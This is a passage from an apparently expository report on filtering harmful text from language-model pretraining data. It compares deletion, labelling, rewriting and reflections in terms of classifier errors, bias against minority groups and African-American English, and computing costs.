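Minder and colleagues audited SafeLM's classifier using Claude Opus 4.6, which confirmed very few of the worst scores. Opus also gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, the lowest score counted as harmful. Documents scored 3 make up more than half of those that a filter would remove, so most of the removed text may be acceptable. The total loss is still small, because only 4.7% of documents scored 3 or more.

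The audit covered only flagged documents, so it can't be used to estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed. Maini and colleagues estimated this by comparing their two classifiers with scores from GPT-4o-mini. Together, the classifiers caught 95% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or more, but only 75% of those it scored 3 or more. If the classifiers' errors were independent, these figures would be 98% and 85%, so the two tend to miss the same documents. Older tools did far worse. For example, a profanity checker like the one used on the Pile caught 9% of the documents scored 3 or more.

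Toxicity classifiers also make more mistakes on text by or about some groups than others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that several methods for making models less toxic also made them less useful for African-American English and for text that mentions minority identities. They traced this to accidental correlations in the data used to train toxicity classifiers. For example, if the word "gay" appears often in abusive comments, a classifier may treat the word as a sign of abuse.

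Welbl and colleagues found the same problem in their filtered models. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on text about the women. Among the ethnic groups they compared, filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also affected tweets in African-American English, which already made up only 0.07% of C4's documents, more than tweets in white-aligned English. Of the strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring texts from the heavily detoxified models to be harmless.

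These results are from 2021, and classifiers have changed since then. But Stranisci and Hardmeier more recently tested filtering strategies from the technical reports they surveyed. They found that the filters removed harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented in the data.

### What an error does to each method

An invented example shows the consequences. Suppose that text by or about some group makes up 1% of a corpus and is all harmless. A classifier wrongly flags 30% of it and flags 5% of everything else. The group's share of the unflagged and flagged text is then

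unflagged: (0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.7%

flagged: (0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 5.7%

A filtered model trains only on the unflagged text, where the group appears about a quarter less often than it should. A labelled model that learned its distributions perfectly would write about the group equally rarely after the "good" token. Unlike a filtered model, it still learns from the flagged passages. This is an advantage, but it also teaches the model that the group is almost six times as common in "bad" text as in the whole corpus.

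With harmfulness tags and safety verdicts, the same error affects users. A model that learns to predict the classifier's decisions will treat 30% of this group's harmless writing as unsafe. If the provider stops an answer whenever the model predicts a warning, people who write in the group's dialect will get more refusals than others.

A false alarm can do more damage when the text is rewritten than when it is deleted. Under SafeLM's recipe, a wrongly flagged wedding announcement for two men could become a talk to schoolchildren about a sensitive topic. A page in African-American English would probably lose its dialect, because the rewriting model writes like a teacher or a presenter. A chemical safety data sheet with a high enough harm score could become a dialogue in which someone declines to explain how to handle the chemical. SafeLM's ordinary refusal rate after the change in post-training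 suggests that such dialogues did little lasting harm, at least to general helpfulness.

False alarms do the least harm with reflections, because the document stays in the corpus and the model that writes the comment reads the text and can treat a harmless page as harmless. Minder and colleagues chose a cautious threshold for this reason. A developer could add a similar check to rewriting by letting the rewriting model return a harmless page unchanged.

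Deletion, rewriting and reflections leave a missed harmful page in the corpus unchanged, but labelling also gives it the "good" token. NVIDIA's method reduces this risk by leaving passages with middling scores unlabelled.

### Computing time

Minder and colleagues published detailed figures for their method. One GPU-hour is an hour of work by a single graphics processor:

| Task | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
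| Scoring a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens | 579 |
| Writing reflections for 51.4 million documents | 13,012 |
| Writing the post-training answers | about 160 |
| Pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens | 6,300 |
| Extra stage for reflections in midtraining | 1,900 |

Deletion and control tokens require only scoring the documents. Writing the reflections took twice as long as pretraining the model, though they make up only 0.55% of the training text. The model that wrote them had to process long instructions with each document, and text generation uses hardware inefficiently, reaching 5% to 15% of the processors' theoretical speed, compared with about 40% in pretraining. Most of the extra midtraining time was spent on padding, which a better implementation would avoid.

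The relative cost of reflections falls as models get larger. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so its cost depends on the size of the model, while the cost of the reflections depends only on the documents and the writer. If N is the number of parameters in billions, the figures above imply

reflection time / pretraining time ≈ (13,012 / 6,300) × (3 / N) ≈ 6.2 / N

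For the team's 1.7-billion-parameter model, this predicts a ratio of 3.6, close to the actual ratio of 3.3 (2,631 GPU-hours to 790). For a 70-billion-parameter model, it predicts a ratio of about 0.09. Developers can also reuse the same reflections for several models.

Training a large model may justify using a better model to write the reflections, however, and that could cancel the saving. Minder and colleagues estimated early on that annotating the same documents with Kimi K2.5, the stronger model they used to judge sample reflections, would have taken roughly 850,000 GPU-hours.

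Maini and colleagues don't give the computing time for rewriting, but a rough estimate is possible. A model needs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes or generates. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a quarter of the 6.1 × 10²¹ needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. If generation was as inefficient as it was for the reflections, rewriting could have taken about as long as pretraining.

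SafeLM's scoring may also have taken a lot of computation. One of its two classifiers was a chat model with 7 billion parameters, which uses about 14 billion operations per token. Training SafeLM takes about 10 billion operations per token, so if the classifier read the whole corpus, scoring the text took more computation than training on it. Minder and colleagues' classifier has only 434 million parameters, so scoring with it took far less computation, but the audit shows how inaccurate its scores were.

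Labelling also takes human work. Six members of the team that wrote the reflections reviewed 83 samples and used their reviews to tune a judge model's instructions over about 50 versions. The final version agreed with the reviewers about 80% of the time on whether to accept a reflection. It accepted 95% of the chosen writer's samples overall, but about 91% of those on the most harmful documents. Rating toxic text can also distress people. Welbl and colleagues let their annotators switch to other tasks or leave the project, and some did.

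Minder and colleagues argue that computing time will matter less than the supply of text. They cite estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold each year, while web text grows by about 3%. This favours methods that keep every document, but their advantage over a mild filter is small, because deleting 5% of web text would cancel less than two years of its growth.
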